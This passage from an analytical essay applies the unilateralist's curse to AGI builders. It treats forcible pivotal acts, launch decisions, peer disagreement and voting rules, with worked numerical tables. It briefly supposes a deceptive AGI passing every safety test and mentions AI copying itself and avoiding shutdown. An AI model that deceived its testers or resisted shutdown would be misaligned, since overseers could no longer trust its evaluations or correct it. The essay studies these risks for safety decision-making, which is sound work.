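T_opt(N) = the T that maximises ∫ V · P(V) · [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

The prior P(V) is how likely a step is to have value V before anyone has studied it. F(V − T) is the chance that one actor's estimate of that step passes the threshold, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead. The integral is therefore the average value of what the group does.

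Bostrom and colleagues assume that V* and the errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. They also assume that the errors are independent, that every actor knows all this, and that all actors use the same threshold. The best threshold is then 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Solving the formula for larger groups gives 1.13 for five and 1.51 for ten.

| Number of actors | Best threshold | Chance of a harmful step (V* = −1), acting above zero | Chance of a harmful step (V* = −1), using the threshold | Chance of missing a good step (V* = +1), using the threshold |
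|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 9% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82% | 6% | 3% |

The threshold is the estimate at which the step has zero expected value for an actor whose choice determines whether it is taken. If only one actor can take the step and that actor estimates the step's value at 1, the expected value is 0.5, because the prior pulls the estimate halfway back to zero. If three others could also have taken the step and all their estimates were below 1, the expected value falls to zero.

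The prior can matter as much as the number of actors. If steps of this kind are usually harmful, with an average value of −1 instead of zero, the threshold for five actors rises from 1.13 to about 1.6, and a lone actor's threshold rises from zero to 1. Someone who thinks most attempts to seize decisive power go badly should therefore set a high threshold for a pivotal act even if only one builder could attempt it.

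Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proves that no actor can do better by abandoning the best shared rule, provided that the actors want the same thing, are equally likely to see any given evidence, and can't communicate. Because the actors are interchangeable, a small change of rule by one of five has the same effect on the expected outcome as all five changing by a fifth as much. The joint change can't improve on the best shared rule, so neither can the individual change.

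Armstrong adds that giving the actors different roles might do better than any shared rule. When the 15 scientists all randomise, they make the wrong decision about 30% of the time. If they had agreed beforehand that only one of them would decide, the error rate would be 25%, but they have no way to choose that person without communicating.

### A pivotal act with good odds

Suppose a builder estimates the failure risk of its pivotal act at 10% and the baseline risk at 60%. Even with this 50-point gap, the builder has to allow for the possibility that it is the most optimistic of several actors who could attempt the act.

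Log-odds are a convenient scale for this because they can take any value, whereas a probability estimate of 10% can't be 20 percentage points too high. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 60% risk of catastrophe without the act has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. A 10% risk with the act has odds of 1/9 and log-odds of −2.20. The gap is 2.60, which means that the odds of catastrophe are 13.5 times as high without the act.

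With five possible actors, the builder should subtract a selection effect of 1.16 times the spread of errors from its gap. The case for acting disappears once the spread passes about 2.2. With two possible actors, the selection effect is 0.56 times the spread, and the case for acting holds until the spread reaches about 4.6.

| Spread of errors in the gap | Gap after correction, 2 actors | Gap after correction, 5 actors | Gap after correction, 10 actors |
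|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.28 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.89 | −2.01 |

A spread of 2.2 means that a typical estimate of the gap is wrong by a factor of about nine in the odds. That would be a large error for an engineer judging a familiar machine, but it is not large by the standards of this debate. A 25% chance of catastrophe, the top of Amodei's range, has log-odds of −1.1, and a 95% chance has log-odds of 2.9, so these two estimates of q alone differ by 4.0. They come from people with opposite views, so the difference is probably larger than the typical error, but it makes a spread of 2 or more plausible.

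This correction is rough. It is exact only if the builder has no prior opinion of how good such acts are, and if errors in log-odds are normal and independent. It treats a gap in log-odds as the value of the act, although the difference between the probabilities is what matters. It also uses the simplest comparison of q and f, in which a successful act removes all the danger.

### The same test for a launch

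A builder deciding whether to deploy an AGI faces the same problem. Suppose it estimates a 10% risk of catastrophe and thinks the benefits would justify a risk of up to 25%, a gap of 1.10 in log-odds. With five builders, the case for launching disappears once the spread of errors passes 0.94, or a factor of about 2.6 in the odds. With two, it disappears at about 1.9. On these figures, it takes less error to undo the case for an ordinary launch than the case for the pivotal act, because the margin is smaller.

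Other builders want to launch because they think their rivals are more dangerous. In the example from Tan's model, a builder believes that its own AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% chance, a gap of 0.85 in log-odds. With five builders, that gap disappears if the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.73. A typical error of about a factor of two in the odds would therefore be enough to cancel the argument that a careful builder should go first.

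The correction does not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a matter of values. On Bostrom's simplest calculation for people alive today, any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If a builder accepted that limit and estimated its own risk at 10%, the gap between the two would be 5.7 in log-odds. That is large enough to pass the correction with a spread of up to 4.9, even among five builders.

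Supporters of pivotal acts who tell AI companies to distrust their own confidence have to discount their confidence in their own plans in the same way. A company that rejects pivotal acts because an overconfident builder would probably attempt them has the same reason to doubt its own judgement that its next model is safe. The discount also applies to sabotage, which is a spoiler case, meaning that one actor can block what the others would allow. A state considering an attack on a rival's project should estimate the project's danger on the assumption that every other state able to attack it is less alarmed.

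### Waiting

Many steps that look worthwhile now can wait until the actor has learned more. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), on the strategy of the effective altruism movement, argues that under high uncertainty there is often reason to avoid or delay decisions that are hard to undo. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* gives the usual form of the argument, which is that a step worth taking if this were the only chance may still be worth postponing because there will be another.

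Suppose a builder thinks there is a 70% chance that its pivotal act would lower the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points and a 30% chance that it would raise the risk by 40 points. Acting now lowers the risk by an average of 23 points. If another year of testing would show which is true, the builder could act only if that would lower the risk, for an average reduction of 35 points. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity during the year is more than about 34%.

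The curse strengthens the case for waiting. If the builder lowers its estimate from 70% to 50% to correct for having the highest one, acting now is worth only 5 points, while waiting for the test results is worth 25. Acting at once is then justified only if the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting exceeds 80%. But waiting helps only if the tests can distinguish a good plan from a bad one. If a deceptive AGI would pass them all, the builder learns nothing and exposes everyone to another year of danger.

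Tan notes that in ordinary investment, the value of waiting rises with the damage a mistake would do, but falls when investors fear coming second. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) finds a related effect in a game where players can gather information before taking a risky action. The greater the advantage of acting first, the more a player stands to lose by continuing to gather information.

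Knowing how close a rival is could make an actor more or less cautious. Tan argues that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the risks properly. But if monitoring showed that the leader was about to finish, the player behind might rush out an unsafe AGI. Tan suggests combining monitoring with a share of the prize for the loser.

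A rival about to launch also weakens the argument for planning only for the decisive case, because that argument assumes that the outcome is the same whoever acts. If the rival's AGI would be more dangerous, a builder's choice matters even when somebody else would otherwise go ahead, since it can replace the rival's launch with a less dangerous one. The builder then has to compare its own launch with the rival's rather than with no launch. It still has reason to distrust its answer, because the most alarmed builder is the one most likely to believe that a rival is about to finish.

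### More rivals, higher or lower bar

Rivals affect the decision in two opposite ways. Each additional builder who could attempt a pivotal act strengthens the selection effect, so the actor needs a larger gap to justify acting. But each additional builder may also launch an unsafe AGI, and that possibility raises the baseline risk and widens the gap.

Suppose the failure risk is 10% and the spread of errors is 2. In one version, each rival adds an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. In the other, the danger comes from a single flaw that all builders share, so q is 60% regardless of how many there are.

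| Number of builders | Correction | q if each rival adds its own risk | Corrected gap if each rival adds its own risk | Corrected gap if q stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 20% | −0.32 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 59% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 87% | 0.98 | −0.47 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 99% | 2.69 | −1.13 |

As the field grows, the case for a pivotal act gets stronger despite the curse if each rival adds its own risk, but weaker if all the builders would fail for the same reason. Real builders are probably somewhere in between, because they use similar methods but take different amounts of care.

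An actor that cites a crowded field as evidence that q is high has to count the same field when it corrects for selection. It can leave out only rivals that could launch an unsafe AGI but could not carry out a pivotal act. Some weaker builders may fit that description, but the strongest rivals, which are also the most likely to launch soon, do not.

### When the rule fails

The correction is only as accurate as the actor's estimate of the spread of its own errors. In the example with five actors, a builder that thinks the spread is 1 when it is really 2.5 would cut its gap from 2.60 to 1.44 and go ahead. With the right spread, the gap would be −0.30 and the builder would hold back. Overconfidence therefore both inflates the builder's estimate and shrinks the correction for it. An actor that wants to go ahead can also justify doing so by assuming a small spread or counting few rivals.

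Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the sophisticated version of the approach may typically be infeasible. In practice, other actors have different priors, and their number is uncertain. They say the equations in their 2013 paper can allow for this, but the model becomes far more complex. People also have limited powers of calculation, and the value of an action can seldom be expressed as a single number.

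*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites more hopeful evidence from a 2000 experiment in which individual jurors' votes reflected the subtle strategic effects of a unanimity rule, and a 2003 study in which firms bidding at federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But firms that bid regularly can learn from their losses, while the first builder to launch an AGI or attempt a pivotal act may have no earlier attempts to learn from.

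A builder's restraint also achieves less when others ignore the rule. If all five actors use the threshold of 1.13, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step with V* = −1 is 8%. If one of them acts on any estimate above zero, the chance rises to 21%, and if two do, it is 33%. These figures hold only if the actors who ignore the rule are no more optimistic than the others. If only those who would have held back anyway adopt the rule, it prevents nothing and the chance stays at 58%.

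Carelessness in others can be a reason to raise one's own threshold for acting. When two actors both follow the rule, each should use a threshold of 0.54. If one acts on anything above zero, the other's best threshold rises to about 0.84, because the careless actor's decision to hold back is stronger evidence against the step. This holds when the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, as with publishing a dangerous discovery.

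The case for waiting may not hold among AI builders. A careful builder that waits may let a careless one launch first, and it can reasonably count that as a risk of waiting. But any builder that thinks its rivals are careless can make this argument, even if it is wrong about which of them is careless.

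## How far should an actor defer to those who disagree?

An actor that uses a threshold only has to imagine that the others disagree, but often they have already said so. The actor can then defer by changing its opinion, or by keeping its opinion and not acting on it. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for the second option is "comply in action, defy in thought".

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) quotes the economist Scott Sumner as saying that he should argue for his own models whatever the consensus is, because that helps the profession find the truth. But if economists like him became dictators, he says, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own". A builder with the only AGI would be in something like the dictator's position.

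### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle of conformity, their rule that actors should become less ready to take or block a step alone:

- **Sharing reasons.** The actors exchange data and arguments in the hope that they will come to agree.
- **Adjusting beliefs.** Each actor allows for the fact that others judge the step differently. The decision threshold belongs here.
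- **Following a rule.** The actors hand the decision to the group, or to one of its members, whatever each of them believes.

Their simplest rule, which is deliberately silly, is that the tallest actor able to take the step decides and everyone else holds back. This removes the curse because height is unrelated to how favourably an actor judges the step. But it doesn't protect against the tallest actor's mistakes, and nobody is likely to adopt it. The table compares it with the other methods for five actors with independent errors.

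| What the five actors do | Chance of taking a harmful step (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good step (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each uses the threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 1% |

Sharing works best, but less well when the actors make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a harmful step after sharing is about 10%.

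Consulting the other actors is the hardest of the three approaches. Bostrom and colleagues note that communication takes time, that the actors may not know who the others are, and that revealing the information may itself be the dangerous step. Consultation is even harder for a pivotal act, because the people best able to judge the plan are often its targets. A builder can't ask its rivals to review a plan for disabling their computers without warning them. Builders deciding whether their systems are ready to launch can consult more easily, since they can compare safety tests without threatening each other.

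The remaining option is to follow a rule, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest three serious ones. An actor can defer to existing laws and customs, take part in a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and follow the result. They suggest deferring to laws and customs only where the curse would be lifted if everyone did so. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for that danger.

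This rule counts strongly against the forcible kind of pivotal act that Critch criticizes. It does much less to restrain builders, because a company can develop AGI without breaking the law. Legality alone doesn't justify going ahead, though, because the curse remains if the law lets every builder proceed. National laws can also recreate the problem among states, since the state with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

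An imagined vote needs no law or communication. The actor asks whether most of those able to take the step would favour it, and goes ahead only if it thinks they would. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so the guess will be biased. Bostrom and colleagues think the rule still helps if the most optimistic actors realise they are optimists. A builder planning a pivotal act probably would realise this, because such plans are rare and unpopular. A builder about to launch an AGI could more easily persuade itself that its rivals would do the same.

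### What disagreement does to a belief

A rule about action doesn't settle what the actor should believe. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event, and so can't "agree to disagree", if they start with the same prior probabilities, update them rationally on evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

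Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney. Somebody flips two coins out of sight, then tells one person how the first landed and another how the second landed. Each has to estimate the chance that both are heads. Both coins landed heads, so each person says 50%. Anyone told tails would have said zero, so each can work out from the other's answer that the other coin is heads, and both move to 100%.

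Neither of them compromised, since the average of their first answers was 50%. They agreed because each opinion revealed the evidence behind it. The same can happen with builders. Suppose two builders each start by giving a plan an even chance of being safe, then run independent tests that each raise the estimate to 80%. Each test gives odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about a 94% chance that the plan is safe. If both builders had relied on the same test, the answer would stay at 80%. An actor therefore needs to know how much separate evidence is behind any agreement or disagreement it hears.

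Real actors rarely meet Aumann's conditions. Bostrom and colleagues find the assumption of identical priors especially doubtful, and add that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. A builder's statements about danger also reach its investors and regulators, so its rivals can't be sure the builder is saying what it thinks.

Philosophers have therefore studied a less idealised case, disagreement between epistemic peers. Matheson's *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* defines peers as people in an equally good position to judge a question, and so equally likely to be right about it. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. They have looked at the same bill and have been equally reliable in the past, so Christensen thinks each should come close to "splitting the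 difference", which here means treating the two answers as about equally likely.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, which says that an actor should give the conclusion of anyone it counts as a peer the same weight as its own. Otherwise, he argues, people could decide they were better judges than their peers merely by noticing how often the peers disagreed with them.

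Elga denies that the equal weight view requires people to suspend judgement about almost everything interesting, even though well-informed friends disagree about most of it. In a dispute such as that over abortion, each side already thinks the other is wrong about many connected questions, and so doesn't regard the other as a peer. This is a reasonable description of how people argue, but it makes the equal weight view less likely to restrain a would-be pivotal actor. A builder that favours a pivotal act usually thinks its critics are also wrong about how AGI works and how governments behave. On Elga's account, the builder can decide that the critics aren't its peers and carry on.

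Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the two people started with. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he argued that once someone has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not undermine their view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) sets out his "Total Evidence View", under which a person should believe whatever all the evidence supports, including the original evidence and the peer's disagreement.

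Suppose two builders study the same tests of a planned pivotal act. One correctly concludes that the tests support a 40% risk of failure, and the other puts the risk at 10%. The baseline risk is 30%, so the act would do harm. If the builders split the difference, both arrive at 25% and favour the harmful act. On Kelly's view, the builder that read the tests correctly should stay closer to 40%, and its peer should move further.

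The mistaken builder also thinks it read the tests correctly. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* grants that Kelly's challenge is ingenious but holds that something close to equal weight has to be right. Equal weight also has a practical advantage for an actor deciding alone, who can apply it without knowing who made the mistake. It works better with more peers. If two more builders also read the tests correctly, the average rises to about 33% and the group rejects the act.

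The equal weight view also undermines itself, as Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. Many philosophers reject the view, so anyone who believes it should, by its own standard, believe it less. Lewis accepts that the same objection applies to his own position. He answers that people should be modest about everything except modesty, and he admits that this is inelegant.

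### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Lewis defends a very strong form of deference. He thinks that on virtually every question, a person should give their own conviction no more weight than a single peer's, and should usually give expert opinion more weight than either. If the experts agree, one should believe what they believe. If they don't, one should have little confidence in any answer.

Lewis's main argument is based on what an outsider would believe. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have discussed it at length. Oliver knows their estimates but nothing else about the tree, so his best estimate is 60%. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about how reliable the two of them are, so Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. If Adam then raises his estimate because of the shape of the leaves, he counts that evidence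 twice, because it is already part of his 80%. Averaging helps more when there are more peers. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

Someone who follows this advice holds two opinions, which Lewis calls what they think "by my lights" and what they think "all things considered", after taking other people's views into account. He says that the first is usually more useful to report. If Adam's own view is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, she might average the two and announce 60%. If Charlie, whose own view is 40%, then averages all three figures, he gets 60%. The average of the original opinions is 53%, so Charlie has given Adam's too much weight. This is a good reason to "defy in thought". If builders all copied the most respected one, they would look unanimous but have very little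 information between them.

Yudkowsky attacked this kind of modesty in the same year, in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, but he doesn't claim that people should ignore others. He describes disagreeing with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to give up on sunk costs. He wanted to write a careful script, and she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Salamon had heard all his reasons and still disagreed, and he concluded that her judgement about who was thinking more clearly was at least as good as his. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her, and he is similarly hesitant to disagree with Nick Bostrom.

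Yudkowsky defers to particular people whose judgement has surprised him. He rejects the argument that one should defer to people in general because a foolish person could also claim to have good reasons. He compares this to dreaming. Dreamers often believe that they are awake, and people spend about a third of their time asleep, so anyone who considered only their belief that they were awake would have to conclude that there was a one in three chance they were dreaming. Yudkowsky thinks that a person who is awake has much better evidence than that and should use it, even though a dreamer couldn't.

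This argument bears on pivotal acts because any builder that attempted a bad one would think it was good. Suppose that 30% of such plans are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones pass their builder's tests. If only 5% of the unsound ones pass, a plan that passes is about 89% likely to be sound, and the builder is like a person who is awake. But if the builder's AGI may be deceptive, perhaps 80% of the unsound plans pass too. A plan that passes is then only 34% likely to be sound, compared with 30% before the test. The builder is then like the dreamer, and must rely mostly on the record of similar plans.

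Lewis and Yudkowsky would give a would-be pivotal actor different advice. Suppose a builder thinks its plan would lower the chance of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, while two of its peers think the plan would raise it by 10 points and two others by 20. Following Lewis, the builder averages all five opinions, gets a 2-point increase in risk and holds back. Following Yudkowsky, it asks which of the critics have studied the plan. If only one has, and that one expects an increase of 20 points, the two informed opinions average to a reduction of 15 points, and the builder goes ahead.

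Lewis would ask a builder that dismisses its critics, "How are you better?" Money and ambition may distort other AI companies' judgement, but they may distort the builder's too. If the builder has private evidence, Lewis recommends publishing it to see whether the experts change their minds. A builder with a secret plan can't do that, so it has to predict how the experts would react, and Lewis warns that people usually overrate their own evidence. He says most mavericks who think they have overturned a consensus are wrong.

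If Yudkowsky can follow his own advice and reject the AI industry's confidence because he has examined its arguments, a confident builder about to launch an AGI can reject his alarm because the builder has examined his. Yudkowsky accepts that people can misuse good methods of reasoning, and he compares trying to prevent this to trying to invent a programming language in which nobody can write bad code.

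That is a fair answer if the question is how a good reasoner should think. With the curse, though, the outcome depends on the worst mistake in the group, and a group of builders includes bad reasoners as well as good ones. Somebody can therefore agree with Yudkowsky about belief and still accept a rule against acting alone. A good reasoner who follows the rule will sometimes hold back when acting would have been right, but in return the others won't act when they are wrong. If the others won't follow the rule, the good reasoner has much less reason to follow it.

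### How wide is the disagreement about AI risk?

Sharing reasons would make much of this unnecessary if it led people to agree, but the evidence that it does so about the danger from AI is poor. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting world events, explained their estimates of threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

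*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute that looked for the reasons. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the foundation that funded the study and by members of the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

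The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy.

| | Sceptics (median) | Worried experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
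| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group moved by five points, but not always because of the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between them.

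The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The groups seemed to start from different views of the world. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried experts started from the idea that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

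In Aumann's terms, these are different priors, and more conversation won't necessarily remove the difference. Other scholars have found it somewhat easier to change their minds. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had collaborated on a study with an intellectual opponent said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

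The study of AI risk was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure opinion among experts in general. The forecasts also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. They still help show what "meeting in the middle" would involve. Suppose a builder accepts both groups as its peers, uses their forecasts as estimates of the baseline risk q, and has a pivotal act with a 10% risk of failure that would remove all other danger if it worked.

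| Estimate of q | Value of q | Effect of the act on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.12% | Up by about 10 points |
| Average of the two in log-odds | 1.7% | Up by about 8 points |
| Simple average of the two | 10% | Almost none |
| Worried experts | 20% | Down by 10 points |

The two averages differ by a factor of six. Lewis notes that simple averaging doesn't quite work for technical reasons, and hopes that a more exact method would give much the same results, but the method matters a great deal for probabilities as far apart as these. The high estimate dominates a simple average, while a very low estimate strongly pulls down an average of log-odds. A builder that wanted to act could therefore choose the method that favored acting.

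The disagreement matters less for how careful a builder should be. Several sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to distinguish between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. People whose estimates differ by a factor of 25 could therefore agree that builders should take strict precautions, but they would not easily accept a pivotal act with a 10% failure risk, because it makes sense only if the higher estimate is roughly correct.

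### Who are the peers?

All of this assumes that the actor knows whose opinions to count. The other builders are the obvious candidates because they know the most about the technology and face the same decision, but their average opinion is skewed in the same way as a vote among them, since it leaves out everyone who decided against building. Suppose that many groups consider building AGI, their estimates of its value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and those with an estimate above zero start to build.

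| True value of building (V*) | Share of groups that build | Average estimate, all groups | Average estimate, builders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | +1.00 | +1.29 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | +0.80 |
| −1 | 16% | −1.00 | +0.53 |
| −2 | 2% | −2.00 | +0.37 |

The builders' average estimate of the value of building is above zero even if building is a terrible idea. A builder that defers to the other builders will therefore always decide to continue. The share of groups that chose to build, out of all those that considered it, is a much better guide to the true value, but few people know how many decided against it.

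The same group leans the other way on a pivotal act. People who built AGI because they thought it fairly safe will put q low and see little need for drastic action. They would also lose their own projects if the act succeeded. A builder planning such an act could fairly say that its rivals have a stake in the answer, but it has one too.

Outside experts are free of some of these pressures, but selection affects them too. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose that field. Lewis discounts the specialists' opinion for this reason. People who work on the dangers of AI may likewise have chosen the work because they already thought the danger was large.

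It can also be unclear which experts to defer to. Lewis gives the example of somebody in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Most explosives experts would have said no, while the Manhattan Project's physicists would have said yes. A pivotal act raises several such questions at once. AI researchers may be the best judges of whether an AGI will obey its builder, but they have no special knowledge of whether a nuclear power would start a war over it. Lewis concedes that choosing among groups of experts soon requires the kind of judgement that modesty was supposed to replace. On this point he and Yudkowsky are closer than they first appear, since both end up using their own judgement to decide whom to trust.

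Kelly describes peers partly by comparing their past records, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Superforecasters have predicted many ordinary events successfully, and that skill may or may not carry over to an unprecedented one. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to know by 2030 which group made better short-term forecasts, but it leaves open how much that should change anyone's trust in their forecasts for 2100.

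The largest group an actor could defer to is everyone the decision affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could take an action that two of them favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to count the millions. Most people affected by AGI know less about AI than its builders, so they are not the builders' epistemic peers in Matheson's sense. Their claim to be heard rests on what they stand to lose. They also know better than any builder how much risk they would accept for longer lives or greater wealth, and V* depends on that as well as on the odds.

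An actor can therefore have reason to consult one group about what to believe and another about what to do. A builder should listen to the best judges of AGI risk when estimating the chance that an AGI will escape control, but it has reason to give weight to everyone who would bear that risk when deciding whether to take it. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' cases, four of five nations agree to abide by a joint decision about cooling the planet. The fifth wants to take part in the decision but intends to go ahead regardless. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it, because it gives up nothing in return for its influence over the others. A reckless AI builder could lose its say for the same reason, though its test results would still be useful for estimating the risk.

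The result of an imagined vote can depend on which group votes. Other builders would probably favour continuing to build and oppose a pivotal act. In the 2023 study, the worried experts' estimates could support such an act, but the superforecasters' estimates rule it out. The general public would probably dislike both a gamble on AGI and a company that seized control of everyone else's computers. That last guess needs evidence, but a builder has to make some such guess to use the imagined-vote rule.

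### The objection from history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that a world that had always followed the principle of conformity might have been worse. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the downsides.

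Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would not have leaked them.

One of their replies is that successes like Ellsberg's may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that he could have imagined a vote that included people without clearance. Many of them might have wanted him to publish, and counting them could reverse the result. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that some of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in the actions that the papers exposed, so they may not have been judging the common good. If so, the case doesn't fit the model, and their silence was poor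 evidence about the value of leaking.

These replies defend the principle but make it easier to evade. An actor planning a pivotal act could use both, by counting the frightened public instead of its rivals and by calling the rivals self-interested. The principle restrains an actor only if the actor decides who gets a vote before it knows how they would vote.

Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply accepts that acting alone may have done more good than harm. The curse pushes people towards acting, but other forces have held them back, including fear of punishment and deference to authority. If those forces were too strong, the curse may have moved the world closer to the right amount of independent action, and removing it would then have made things worse, even though it is a bias. They think such forces have weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes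 for being original and for being first.

The LessWrong post disputes the last part. It lists forces that still discourage acting alone, such as loyalty to friends, lawsuits, lost funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but argues that people in those fields already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm. It recommends debating the specific harms of a step instead of appealing to a general rule.

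Several commenters replied that the past is a poor guide to technologies that can do irreversible damage everywhere at once. One said that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could end human history. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same about their own time.

A simple calculation supports the first commenter. Suppose that 99% of the steps people take alone bring a benefit of 1, and 1% do harm of 1,000. The average step has a value of about −9. But after 50 such steps, there is still a 61% chance that no disaster has happened, and anyone who checked the record would conclude that acting alone was always good. If the disaster is human extinction, any record that people can check will contain no disasters.

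Pivotal acts and AGI building also face different outside pressures. Anyone who attempted a forcible pivotal act would face criminal law, hostile governments and perhaps war. By Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning, these deterrents may already offset the curse, and an extra rule of conformity could make even a justified act too unlikely. Building AGI attracts investment, skilled staff and admiration, so outside pressures add to the curse, and the objection from history does much less to defend builders.

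## Do joint decisions avoid the curse?

The unilateralist's curse depends on the rule that one actor's approval is enough for a step to go ahead. A group can change that rule without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose five actors judge a step independently, each with a typical error of 1, and the step goes ahead only if enough of them favour it.

| Votes needed, out of five | Chance of taking a harmful step (V* = −1) | Chance of missing a good step (V* = +1) |
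|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Under a majority vote, the middle estimate decides instead of the highest one, so a single wild misjudgement cannot decide the outcome alone. Bostrom and colleagues find that this brings a group close to the payoff it would get if it knew V*. Averaging everyone's estimates does slightly better, with a 1% chance of taking the harmful step, because a vote gives a strong opinion no more weight than a weak one. Shared mistakes make both methods less reliable. If the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a majority approves the harmful step about 11% of the time.

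The best number of votes to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Each of these actors is right 84% of the time, so if good and harmful steps are equally common, requiring a majority of three produces the fewest mistakes. But if wrongly acting is more than about five times as bad as wrongly holding back, the group should require four votes, and above about 150 times, all five. Someone who counts future generations could easily think that a premature AGI launch is more than 150 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, though someone who counts only people alive now, as Bostrom does in his calculation about superintelligence, probably would not.

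Groups have sometimes adopted a joint rule without a law requiring it. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of lifting the curse by consensus. It was a favourable case, since the pause lasted less than a year and the scientists were not competing for a prize as large as the one AGI builders expect.

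### When one refusal is enough

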